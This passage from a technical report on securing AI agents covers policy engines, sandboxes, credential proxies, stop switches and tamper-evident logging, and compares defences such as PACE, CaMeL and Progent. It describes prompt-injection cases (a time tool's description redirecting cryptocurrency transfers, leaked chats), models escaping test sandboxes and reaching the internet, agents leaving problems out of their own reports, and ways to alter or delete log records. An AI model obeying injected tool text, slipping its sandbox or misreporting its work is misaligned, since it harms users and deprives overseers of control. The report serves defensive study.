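Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and an action to enforce. Their example concerns a bank transfer, and asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a verified family member. The same form suits the invoice rule:

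```
rule @hold_payment
trigger pay_invoice
check !within_automatic_limit
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `within_automatic_limit` is a small Python function that a developer writes. It can read the agent's earlier steps, so it could add up the payments in the current run. A total for the whole day would need storage that all runs share.

If no rule applies, Progent blocks the action, whereas AgentSpec allows it. Under AgentSpec, an agent that found a second payment tool called `send_payment` could therefore use it without triggering the rule above. AgentSpec can also enforce a rule by asking the model to reconsider its action, but this leaves the decision to a model that an attacker may have influenced.

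To test the rules, the researchers asked an agent to write and run 25 kinds of risky code. The agent prepared 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% fits only if one leaves out 58 programs that turned out not to contain the flaw in question. The researchers then examined the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. They gave the agent the risky requests openly, so the experiment measures how well the rules recognise dangerous code but not how they perform against prompt injection.

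In a separate test with simulated household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task and reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions for a code agent took 2.83 milliseconds on average, compared with 25.4 seconds for the agent's whole run.

### Logic rules over several calls

ToolGuardian, which also vets tools before admission, authorizes calls at run time with answer set programming. In this method a developer states facts and rules, and a solver works out everything that follows from them. The daily limit is easy to express this way:

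```
hold(Day) :- day(Day),
             #sum { Amount,Id : payment(Id,Amount,Day) } > 1000.
```

The rule requires approval for a day's payments if they total more than 1,000, including the payment awaiting a decision. Ravindran and Deochake mainly use such rules for dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service. Each step can be normal for some task, so their system also considers what the current task permits. For example, a weather query may use the network, but the same connection looks suspicious after the agent has read a file of credentials.

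The researchers tested 20 scenarios, some with a single call and others with several. The logic rules, an ordinary scoring program and a language model given the same facts each classified all 20 correctly, so the test can't show that logic programming is more accurate. Logic programming's advantage is that a reviewer can trace which facts and rules led to a refusal. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of calls and about effects that differ from a tool's declared behaviour.

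The scenarios used the fullest evidence about each tool, including its source code. A company usually can't get the source code for a remote currency server, and the solver can only use facts that someone has collected.

### Following data into a call

Rules about single calls can also miss a secret being copied to a permitted destination. Liu gave agents' programs access to real MCP servers and had them copy a secret. Rules about tools and destinations stopped the copy if the destination was off limits, but if the agent was allowed to write to the destination file or web address for other reasons, the secret went through as an ordinary argument.

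Blocking all outside messages after the agent had read a secret stopped these leaks, but it also stopped an unrelated note. A third method gave the agent only a handle for the secret, and the system moved the secret itself only to destinations allowed to receive it. This stopped the leaks and let the unrelated note through. It failed if the agent already had the secret from elsewhere, and no method worked when the secret's label was wrong or missing.

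CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks data more thoroughly. It derives a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. For "pay the invoices due this week", the plan might be to read the mailbox, extract the vendor and amount from each invoice, and request payment. An email can supply these values but can't add a step, such as forwarding the mailbox. CaMeL also attaches restrictions to each value, such as which recipients may see it. An attacker can still put a false amount in an invoice, because the plan takes the amount from the email. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful.

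Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, leave the agent's planning alone and examine each call just before it runs:

1. PACE freezes the arguments, so that nobody can change them during the check.
2. It compares each argument with values it has seen before, to find out whether the argument came from the user, the company or an untrusted source such as an email.
3. It lists the effects that the tool's definition declares, such as changing a record or sending data out.
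4. A path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to a dangerous effect, and finds the cheapest way to cut it. This usually means blocking the call.
5. An effect check asks whether the user's request authorizes these effects, for this target and within this budget.

In the purchasing case, the employee's request could authorize payments to registered vendors. An instruction in an email can't extend that authority, because PACE derives it only from the user's request. PACE tracks data less reliably, because it detects a secret in several standard encodings but not after the model has paraphrased, translated or split it.

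### How PACE compares with CaMeL and Progent

Li and colleagues ran all three systems on AgentDojo with models from 2026. In the table, the first number is the success rate of the most effective type of attack, and the second is the share of users' tasks that the agent completed.

| Protection | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
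| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| Progent | 3.0% / 57.8% | 61.5% / 64.0% | 69.0% / 62.9% |
| PACE | 0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

Progent does far worse here than in its own tests, and CaMeL reduces usefulness much more than PACE does. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, agents with CaMeL completed almost no tasks. A plan made in advance may not suit tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent reads.

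One reason not to rely on the exact figures is that PACE's own developers ran the comparison. The rates of nearly 100% without protection are also surprising, because when Liu planted instructions in AgentDojo tasks, they reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions and the model never tried to carry them out. The models and attacks differed, but the contrast is large. PACE's results for a third benchmark also seem to contain a copying error, since five figures for CaMeL are identical to those of an unrelated defence in another table.

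The tested version of PACE also lacks the design's full guarantees, because it can run a call that fails the path check if the effect check accepts it. On 198 AgentDojo cases with Qwen, the path check alone stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, which explains why the effect check can override it. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, with 64.6% of tasks completed. The complete system completed 67.2% of tasks and was no more secure than the effect check alone. PACE's results are therefore better evidence for rules based on the user's request than for tracking where data came from.

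PACE's effect on usefulness also depended on which tasks were tested. Across the full benchmarks, it lowered usefulness by at most three percentage points, but on a selection of 60 AgentDyn tasks, the completion rate halved from 66.7% to 33.3%.

Li and colleagues also tested 30 attacks that adapted to the defence, of which 21 succeeded without protection and none succeeded with PACE. All 30 attempted something the user's request did not authorize, which is where PACE should be strongest. Among all 629 combinations of user task and attack in the benchmark, the authority check would refuse about 60%. The rest involve actions that the user's request could plausibly cover, so PACE must catch them another way. The paper does not report how much delay PACE adds.

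### Who writes the rules

The finance department knows which vendors are genuine, developers know what a tool's arguments do, and the security team knows how attackers might misuse them. A useful rule needs all of this knowledge. *AGENTCAP* (2026) based its policies on tool definitions and task descriptions, and finalized them before testing. The policies list each tool's permitted purposes and mark which arguments need protection and which data comes from untrusted sources. They don't rely on matching suspicious phrases, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the attack.

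Rules can block legitimate work even when the person writing them knows what each task requires. Liu took the permissions for each AgentDojo task from the benchmark's own solution. In tests without attacks, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks with no controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway's rules and 59 of 67 with the runtime's. Writing such rules is harder for a company, because it can't read all its agents' future tasks in advance.

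Across these and other runs, the controls refused 241 changes. Liu found that 219 of them differed in substance from the model solution, so the refusals were rarely about spelling or format. But some of these differences may not have been mistakes, because the refused call only gave an event a different title or time, which the user might have accepted.

A model can draft rules faster than people can, but its rules have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of their examples, and these rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some were too narrow and protected only the configuration files named in the examples. One rule for the household robots was too broad and banned all pouring, even to water a plant. A reviewer can find such errors by testing each draft rule on calls it should allow and calls it should block.

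Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, lets a company set fixed rules that take priority over the ones a model drafts for each task. The model can't override the company's prohibitions. However, if the company's rules explicitly permit a call, Progent allows it without checking the task's policy. If those rules allow all payments up to 500, a stricter policy for a particular task has no effect on those payments. The company's rules should therefore contain prohibitions, and permit only calls that are harmless in every task.

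### Approval by a person

Holding a call for approval is only useful if the approval applies to exactly that call. MCP lets a server answer a call with a question, and Liu uses this feature to ask for approval. The server sends the client a protected record containing the caller, the tool, the exact request, an expiry time and a single-use number. When the client returns the record with the user's answer, the server checks it and the caller's current permissions, then runs the call. An approval to pay Alder $700 can't be used to pay anyone else or to pay Alder twice. It doesn't prove that a person read the request, since a program could have clicked the button.

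A tool can change while a call waits for approval. Kim and Kang had GPT-5.6 Sol prepare calls that left out the recipient because the tool had a safe default. While the calls waited, they changed the default to a different recipient, and all 12 calls used the new default. An approval request should therefore state every value that matters, including defaults, and a change to the tool should cancel the request.

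The enforcement point should also write the approval request from the call's actual arguments, because a misled model might describe the payment wrongly. For an invoice, the approver needs to see the vendor, the account, the amount, the original document and the reason for the hold. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved a message without seeing most of it, and a better policy would not have fixed that dialog.

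People who receive many requests may start to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In Liu's table, accepting every request let 11 of 18 attacks through, while declining all high-risk requests let only three through but blocked 11 of 25 legitimate tasks. Real reviewers would fall somewhere between these extremes, but none of these experiments measured how people's attention changes over a working day.

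Designers can at least reduce the number of approval requests. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. That is encouraging, but users would care more about how often they are interrupted each day. False alarms matter too. In AgentSpec's test with risky code, about one in six flagged programs was harmless, and the share would probably be higher in normal work, where most code is safe.

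The daily limit can reduce the number of approval requests at the purchasing company by making it safer to raise the limit for single payments. If that limit rises from 500 to 900, the finance department no longer has to approve every invoice between those amounts. An attacker could take more with each payment, but a daily limit of 1,000 still caps the total that can leave the account without review.

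## Limiting what an allowed call can do

The daily limit on payments works because the amount is one of the call's arguments, but many other effects of a call don't appear in the arguments. Suppose the company installs a local version of `convert_currency` and a rule allows it for any amount. The enforcement point checks the arguments 4200, EUR and USD, and allows the call. While the server looks up the rate, its code could also read the employee's private keys or contact another company. The rule may also be too broad. *MCP-38* gives the example of a file tool that can access the user's whole home directory when it needs only one project folder.

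Confinement limits what a running program can reach. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies controls on AI models in use, notes that a sandbox limits what an agent can do with a tool even after the policy layer has authorised the action. Several layers can confine a program, but each leaves gaps.

| Layer | What it can stop in the purchasing case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system restrictions | A local currency server reading the employee's keys | Misuse of the files and services the server needs |
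| Container or virtual machine | The same server altering the rest of the computer | Flaws in the isolation software, and any shared folders |
| Outbound network allowlist | Sending invoices to an unknown address | Misuse of an address on the list |
| Credentials outside the agent | Theft of the bank login | Payments through the component that holds the login |
| Spending and rate limits | Hundreds of payments overnight | Losses below the limit |
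| Stop switch | Further steps after someone notices a problem | Everything the agent has already done |

### Restrictions enforced by the operating system

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, points out that even a trusted local MCP server runs under the host's account and that the protocol does not sandbox the server's code. The currency server can therefore read any file the employee can, unless the operating system prevents it.

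The NSA recommends isolating each tool with standard features such as seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux, or AppContainers on Windows. Seccomp restricts which system calls a program may make, while AppArmor and SELinux restrict which files and other resources it may use. The kernel, the core of the operating system, applies these limits to every request the program makes.

*Aegis OS* (2026), a runtime for coding agents, uses the sandbox built into macOS. Each time the agent starts a program, the runtime writes a sandbox profile that blocks file writes except to a copy of the agent's workspace, its private home folder and a folder for publishing results. The profile also blocks reads from places that hold credentials. These limits also apply to compilers and scripts that the agent starts, which would otherwise bypass any check in the agent's own file tools.

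*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) confines Linux programs without administrator rights. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a small supervising program handles decisions that depend on run-time events. This added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start on the researchers' workstation, and the database Redis ran as fast as it did without confinement. Sandlock can also give the stages of a job different rights. For example, the stage that reads suppliers' mail could have no network access.

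A sandbox has to cover every route to a harmful effect. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists three ways to bypass a sandbox: an unrestricted shell, a helper tool outside the sandbox and an unfiltered communication channel. In Microsoft's AutoGen Studio demonstration, a page in the agent's browser contacted the Studio, which then ran the attacker's command. Restricting only the browsing agent's file access would not have prevented this.

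### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code inside it has to break through another barrier to reach the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine designed to start quickly. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock partly because containers and microVMs take longer to start and require developers to maintain system images.

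Both kinds of isolation can fail. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares isolation programs by how much of each program an attacker can reach, its past vulnerabilities and how quickly its developers fix them. The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench measures whether models can exploit a weakness in a container when one exists. Protection also depends on configuration. If an administrator shares the employee's home folder with a container, the container does not protect the files in that folder.

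Some designs try to undo damage as well as contain it. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), DeltaBox can save or restore an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what changed. Another design wraps each action in a reversible unit. In its developers' own tests, it intercepted every high-risk command and reversed every action it needed to. Such systems can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email or a bank payment. The same survey describes IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's third-party apps from each other and added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries. This separation could hinder the helper tools that collect data from other tools.

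A company should check whether its agents have a sandbox. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI's agent libraries include an isolated environment, while Anthropic supplies only the definitions for its command-line and text-editing tools and leaves the sandbox to the customer. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for macOS, reports, on evidence it calls anecdotal, that most users of coding agents run no sandbox.

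*AgentKernel* (2026) objects that most sandboxes treat everything inside them alike. It proposes a new allowlist for each call, based on the agent's identity and where its inputs and memories came from. This could restrict an agent that has just read a stranger's email, but it relies on the system labelling that email correctly.

### Permission manifests for MCP servers

A sandbox needs to know what each server legitimately requires. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, adapt the permission system of Android phones to MCP. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs. In simplified form, the currency server's manifest might be:

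```json
{
  "description": "Convert an amount into another currency",
  "capabilities": ["mcp.ac.network.client"]
}
```

This entry lets the server request outgoing network access. At launch, the user approves a specific address, such as that of the exchange-rate service. AgentBound then runs the unmodified server in a Docker container that blocks access to other addresses and to all the user's files. If someone tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the launch.

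In one study, language models wrote manifests for 296 popular MCP servers from their code and documentation. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them. Denying network access to every server would therefore break most of them.

The team checked the manifests by sending 96 of them to the servers' developers. Of these developers, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and 71 never replied. AgentBound's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on the 21 who accepted or rejected the manifest.

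The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched these on 787 of 816 individual permissions, about 96.5%. That percentage overstates the models' accuracy because most servers don't need most permissions, and a permission absent from both manifests counts as a match. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 differences, the generated manifest omitted a permission that the researchers had included, which could stop part of a server from working. If these servers need three or four permissions each, as the larger collection suggests, the models missed roughly one in seven. The paper reports a higher recall, 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with 23 omissions. It does not report how many of the 296 servers still worked normally under their generated manifests.

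The first security test used a server built to steal a private login key. Without restrictions, it stole the key. With only the network blocked, the server read the key but could not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not read the key.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, and AgentBound stopped nine of the attacks. One of those nine attacks combines several methods, some of which could still succeed. For ten of the servers, the researchers wrote the manifests by hand during testing, so those results are weak evidence of how well generated manifests work. For the other four, they used manifests generated from the harmless originals, and AgentBound stopped two attacks.

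One of the attacks that got past AgentBound used a tool for telling the time. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. AgentBound did not block the attack because the time server did nothing forbidden and the transfer went through a permitted service. AgentBound also failed to stop an attack on a database query, because the server had to use that database.

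AgentBound adds little delay. Across five servers, it added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to the launch, excluding package download time. Once a server was running, common operations such as reading a file took on average less than a millisecond longer.

### Outbound network control

AgentBound enforces its network list with a firewall. It looks up the IP address of each approved hostname, permits those addresses and blocks the rest. Many websites can share one address, so allowing one site may also allow others. An approved service may also become unreachable if its address changes.

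The container also installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect. Packages from npm can run code during installation, so a malicious one might send data out then. Installing the package in a separate environment with no private files would reduce this risk.

Another method sends all traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on permitted requests. The NSA recommends one that allows only specific web addresses and access methods. In *Aegis OS*, the operating system lets the agent's programs connect only to their proxy, so they can't bypass it by connecting directly.

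An allowlist permits improper uses of an approved service as well as proper ones. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because a blind copy can go through the same email service as the original message. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen chats also left through the service the user wanted to use. Stopping such leaks requires a rule about recipients or content.

A sandbox around a local client does not restrict a remote server. If `convert_currency` runs on the outside firm's machine, the purchasing company can control what it sends and how it uses the reply, but not what the firm's code does with the data. The NSA therefore advises using a local server for private data. The purchasing company could download the day's exchange rates and convert the amount itself, so the firm would not see its invoices.

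### Testing the boundary

Telling a model that it has no internet access does not disconnect it. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the misconfiguration to a third party's test environment. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the tests began could have revealed such an error.

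Even a carefully designed boundary needs testing. In October, OpenAI removed live internet access from the training of its most capable models, then had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

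The purchasing assistant needs network access to receive mail and send payment requests. The company can still test the sandbox by running a program inside it that tries to reach a forbidden address, another agent's files and the internal network. It should repeat the test after every configuration change. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that several recent designs also rely on boundaries that the system enforces, instead of on instructions in a prompt.

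### Credentials the model never sees

Other programs started with the same settings can read the environment variables that hold a local server's credentials. If a key reaches the model's context, it can end up in a message or a tool argument. One developer who reviewed an AgentBound manifest asked for access to named variables instead of all of them. AgentBound's launch step can limit access this way, but the server still receives the key.

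*Aegis OS* keeps raw keys away from its agents. A credential proxy, which nono and some other sandboxes also provide, can do this. The agent's program sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't copy the key from it.

The proxy must identify the calling agent, or one agent could use another's access. In one version of the *Aegis OS* sandbox, agents can see each other's connection points, so each sandbox must also present its own random token. A stolen token is useful only with the local proxy, whereas a stolen bank login might work from anywhere.

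Short-lived credentials and proxies limit the damage from theft, but neither prevents the agent from misusing access it has. If an email misleads the finance agent into requesting a false payment, the proxy will add the bank's key to the request as it would for a real payment, unless a separate rule stops it.

### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit works even if nobody understands how an attack happened. Suppose the system allows at most *r* payments a minute of up to *m* dollars each, and it takes *t* minutes to notice and stop an attack. Without a daily limit, the most the company can lose is

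loss = r × m × t

At two payments a minute of up to $500 each, a ten-minute attack could cost $10,000. A daily limit of $1,000 reduces that loss to $1,000, but an attack that nobody notices for five days could still cost $5,000.

The enforcement point can apply these limits, but a mistake there would remove them. The company could therefore keep only a small balance in the account the finance agent uses and have a person refill it. The bank would then refuse payments beyond that balance even if the company's software failed, provided the account has no overdraft.

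Rate limits also protect against overload. The NSA warns about floods of requests and about tasks that keep creating more tasks. Malla and Siby's attack made agents hand a task back and forth indefinitely, and a limit on handovers per task would end such a loop.

The limit has to match the possible harm. *Beyond Training* reports a quota of 1,000 code executions a minute for Google's Vertex AI. A quota that high can prevent one customer from overloading the service, but an attacker may need only one execution to steal a file.

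### Stopping an agent

OpenAI built a central stop switch for its research systems in 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks jobs using its models and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

1. A monitoring system examines the model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
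2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permission decisions. OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so an attacker can't keep a model running by disabling the switch. An ordinary fault in Control Room can therefore also interrupt legitimate work.

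A company could build a similar switch into its gateway, so that the gateway refuses every call from a halted task. Refusing invoice calls during an outage is usually acceptable, since a late payment costs less than a fraudulent one.

Stopping the model's output does not stop everything the agent has started. A program may still be running in its container, a payment may already be with the bank, and an outside agent may still be working on a delegated task. An access token can remain valid until it expires if servers accept it without checking with the authorization server again. The company would have to identify which programs, payments and remote tasks belong to the job, then shut down the container, contact the bank, revoke the token where possible and ask the outside agent to cancel. A2A lets that agent report a task as cancelled, but the company can't see whether the work has ended.

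## Recording calls and tracing them across agents

A company can find every program, payment and remote task in a halted job only if its systems recorded them at the time and linked the records. It needs the same records to work out why an agent paid the wrong amount, or to notice a problem while the agent is still working.

### Logs, traces and alerts

A log lists events in time order, such as the finance agent calling `pay_invoice` at 09:14. A trace links all the model calls, tool calls and handovers that belong to one task. An alert flags something in those records, such as a tenth refused payment within a minute.

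Monitoring for ordinary web services mostly counts errors and measures delays. According to a guide by the Agentic AI Foundation, this misses many agent failures, because a run can end with a normal status code after the agent has called the wrong tool or used old data. Port of Context's marketing agent, for example, kept failing late in its runs. Someone counted tokens and found that the agent was loading enough text to hit a rate limit, which had looked like a problem with the model.

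The $4,990 payment would also look normal, since every call in it succeeded. To find the mistake, someone has to trace the amount back from the bank to the currency server's reply, which is in a different agent's records.

### What a record should contain

The NSA warns that many MCP implementations keep no logs at all or record only minimal operational data. It recommends logging every tool and model invocation with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. For the invoice payment, a useful record would have these fields:

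| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| User | Employee 1182 | Who started the task |
| Agent | Finance agent, version 3.2 | Which program made the call |
| Delegation chain | Employee, purchasing assistant, finance agent | On whose behalf it acted |
| Tool and version | `pay_invoice` 2.1 and the hash of its definition | Whether the tool had changed since approval |
| Arguments | Vendor Alder, $4,830, invoice 7731 | What the agent asked for |
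| Policy decision | Held by the $500 rule, then approved by the head of finance | Which rule applied and who made the exception |
| Result | Hash of the bank's confirmation | Whether a stored confirmation is the original |
| Time | 09:14:06 UTC | What happened before and after |
| Trace identifier | `4bf9…4736` | Which other events belong to the task |

The enforcement point is a good place to write this record because it receives the actual call and allows or refuses it. It should record refused calls too, since a series of refusals may be the only sign of a failed attack. An agent's own report is less reliable because it can leave out problems, as some coding agents' reports did in Triedman and colleagues' tests. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore advises generating the summary of a run from its trace rather than the model's account.

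The invoice number matters because a single payment can appear in the log as two requests. According to the Model Context Protocol list of changes, a broken response stream under the July version of MCP loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again with a new identifier. The NSA adds that MCP does not enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. If the connection breaks just after the bank has paid, the repeated call could pay Alder a second time. If both records include the invoice number, an investigator can see that they concern the same debt, and the payment server can refuse the second call.

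Investigators can't explain an attack like the WhatsApp demonstration from a log of calls, because the agent never called the malicious tool. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends a "context receipt" for each run, which lists the versions of the prompt and tool catalogue, the tool schemas available to the model, and the documents it retrieved. To save space, the company can store each tool definition once and put only its hash in the receipt.

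If a log stores hashes of results, someone who obtains it could work out a short result, such as an amount, by hashing every plausible value until one matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret, prevents this.

### The purchasing task as a trace

A trace consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, with its start, its duration and the identifier of the operation that caused it. Together the spans form a tree. With the model calls left out, the invoice task might look like this:

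```
trace 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736

invoke_agent purchasing-assistant      user: employee 1182
├─ execute_tool read_mail              invoice for 4,200 EUR
├─ execute_tool convert_currency       4200 EUR -> 4830 USD
└─ invoke_agent finance-agent          request: pay 4,830 USD
   ├─ policy_check pay_invoice         held, then approved
   └─ execute_tool pay_invoice         Alder, 4830 USD
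```

If the currency server had returned a false rate, the tree would show 4,990 on the third line and again in the payment. An investigator could check the day's exchange rate and find the source of the error within minutes.

The tree depends on each program passing the trace identifier to the next. A web standard, W3C Trace Context, defines a value called `traceparent` for this purpose. It contains a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span and a flag for whether the caller recorded the trace. In MCP, the value travels in the request's metadata:

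```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "convert_currency",
    "arguments": { "amount": 4200, "from": "EUR", "to": "USD" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Several MCP libraries already passed on the trace identifier before July 2026, when the specification fixed the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. According to the MCP proposal behind the change, if one library wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` instead, the next program would not recognise it and the trace would break. The specification describes how to pass the identifier on but does not require it. When the purchasing assistant contacts the finance agent over A2A, it can send the same value in an HTTP header.

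### When one agent drops the identifier

If the purchasing assistant hands over the payment without the trace identifier, the finance agent starts a new trace, and the company has two trees. The first ends with a request to the finance agent. The second starts with a request from the purchasing assistant and doesn't include the employee, the email or the currency server.

An investigator can try to match emails to payments by time and amount. This works for a single payment, but if the assistant requested six payments in the same minute and two were for $4,830, the records may not show which email led to which payment. The same problem affects the stop switch, because nothing connects the payment to the halted task.

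A trace identifier also doesn't prove who sent a request, because any caller can send any value. A malicious agent could copy the identifier of a legitimate task to make its own request look like part of that task. The finance agent should therefore record its caller's authenticated identity separately.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a trace that follows a call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next, and appears as one tree. This requires all these programs to send their spans to the same storage system. The outside currency firm keeps its own records, if any, so the purchasing company's tree ends at the call to `convert_currency`. If the firm cooperates, the company can still use the trace identifier to ask what the firm's server did for that trace.

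`baggage` lets a program attach its own data to a trace, such as the name of a test environment. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that this data spreads further than people expect and advises keeping prompts, secrets and users' text out of it. If the assistant put the employee's name in `baggage`, the currency firm could receive it.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

The names `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats and libraries for logs, traces and measurements. Without shared names, a company that uses three agent frameworks would have to search for the same payment in three ways. Support varies among agent programs. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that OpenHands has tracing built in, OpenClaw offers it through an official plugin, and Hermes relies mainly on transcripts.

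The conventions for AI are still unfinished. In June 2026 they moved to their own repository, a change that Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) dates to version 1.42.0 of the general conventions. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository marked them as "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. Names can therefore still change, so an alert that searches for a particular field could fail silently after an update.

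The fields in the version published before the move cover only part of what an investigator needs. The table combines OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* with its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers tool calls.

| Information | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Name, identifier and version of the agent | Required where available or applicable |
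| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| Call identifier and tool description | Recommended if available |
| Arguments and result of the call | Only if the operator opts in |
| List of tool definitions given to the model | Only if the operator opts in |
| User, delegation chain, tool version, policy decision | No field on agent or tool spans |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a trace would show that the finance agent called `pay_invoice` but not whom it paid or how much. It would also omit the false exchange rate. OpenTelemetry leaves out this content because it can be sensitive and large, which is reasonable for a tool whose main users want to find slow or broken services. A company that wants an audit record has to turn on content recording and add its own fields for the user, the delegation chain and the policy decision. All its agents should use the same names for these fields.

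Software advertised as supporting the conventions may use the right names with the wrong data types, or convert the data to another format before storing it. The raw spans from one real task are worth inspecting before anyone relies on the data.

Busy systems often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which can also leave gaps. If a system keeps a random 1%, it has a 99% chance of discarding the trace that contains a particular fraudulent payment. The company should keep every trace that includes a payment and sample only harmless work.

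### The end of MCP's own logging

MCP's Logging feature lets a server send messages to its client, each with one of eight levels from "debug" to "emergency". The July specification deprecated it. Model Context Protocol (2026) tells developers not to adopt it in new software, but existing uses will keep working for at least twelve months. Versions released on or after 28 July 2027 may remove it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of deprecated features.

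*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives redundancy as the reason, since better systems for observing software already exist. Local servers should now write to standard error, a text output channel that the operating system provides to every program. For structured records, the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry. The official Python library's documentation states that "nothing in-protocol replaces" the old feature (Model Context Protocol).

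The loss for auditing is small. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server may send log messages only if the client's request asks for them, and only until the server sends its final response. The server also chooses what to report, so a malicious currency server could log a normal conversion while copying the invoice. The feature helped developers debug servers they trusted.

With a remote server, however, the client doesn't automatically receive anything from the recommended replacements. Standard error output stays on the server's machine, and the server's operator decides where the OpenTelemetry data goes. The purchasing company can record what it sent and received, but would need an agreement with the currency firm to see anything else.

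Another change in July makes records easier to interpret. A server may now ask the user a question only while processing a client request, so every question belongs to a particular call. Earlier versions only recommended this, according to the Model Context Protocol's release candidate notes.

### Making changes to the log visible

An attacker who takes over an agent may also try to change its log. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the hash of each record in the calculation for the next one:

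h(i) = H(h(i−1) ∥ record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ∥ joins two pieces of text, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. If someone changes the vendor in record 2, h(2) no longer matches the record. Correcting h(2) makes h(3) wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

An attacker who can write to the whole log can alter a record and recalculate all the later hashes, which keeps the chain consistent. Deleting the last few records also leaves a valid chain. To detect either change, the company has to store the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't alter it, such as a separate account with different administrators.

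| What goes wrong | Hash chain alone | With the latest hash stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old record | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits it and recalculates every later hash | Not detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes the newest records | Not detected | Detected |
| An agent writes a false record | Not detected | Not detected |
| An agent writes no record | Not detected | Not detected |

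Only the records covered by the last hash stored elsewhere are protected. A system that handles a million calls a day writes about 700 records a minute. If it exports a hash once a minute, an attacker could delete up to about 700 of the newest records without creating a mismatch with the stored hash. For payments, the company could export the hash after every record.

Agents can also protect each other's logs. When the finance agent accepts a task, it can write the purchasing assistant's latest hash into its own log. If someone later rewrites the assistant's earlier records, the recomputed hash won't match the finance agent's copy.

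Missing records need a different check. An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Each agent can send a short message at regular intervals, even when idle, so that the monitoring system can raise an alert if the messages stop. For payments, the company can use a better source by comparing its log with the bank's statement. A payment on the statement without a matching record shows that someone or something bypassed the log.

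### What the records of single agents don't show

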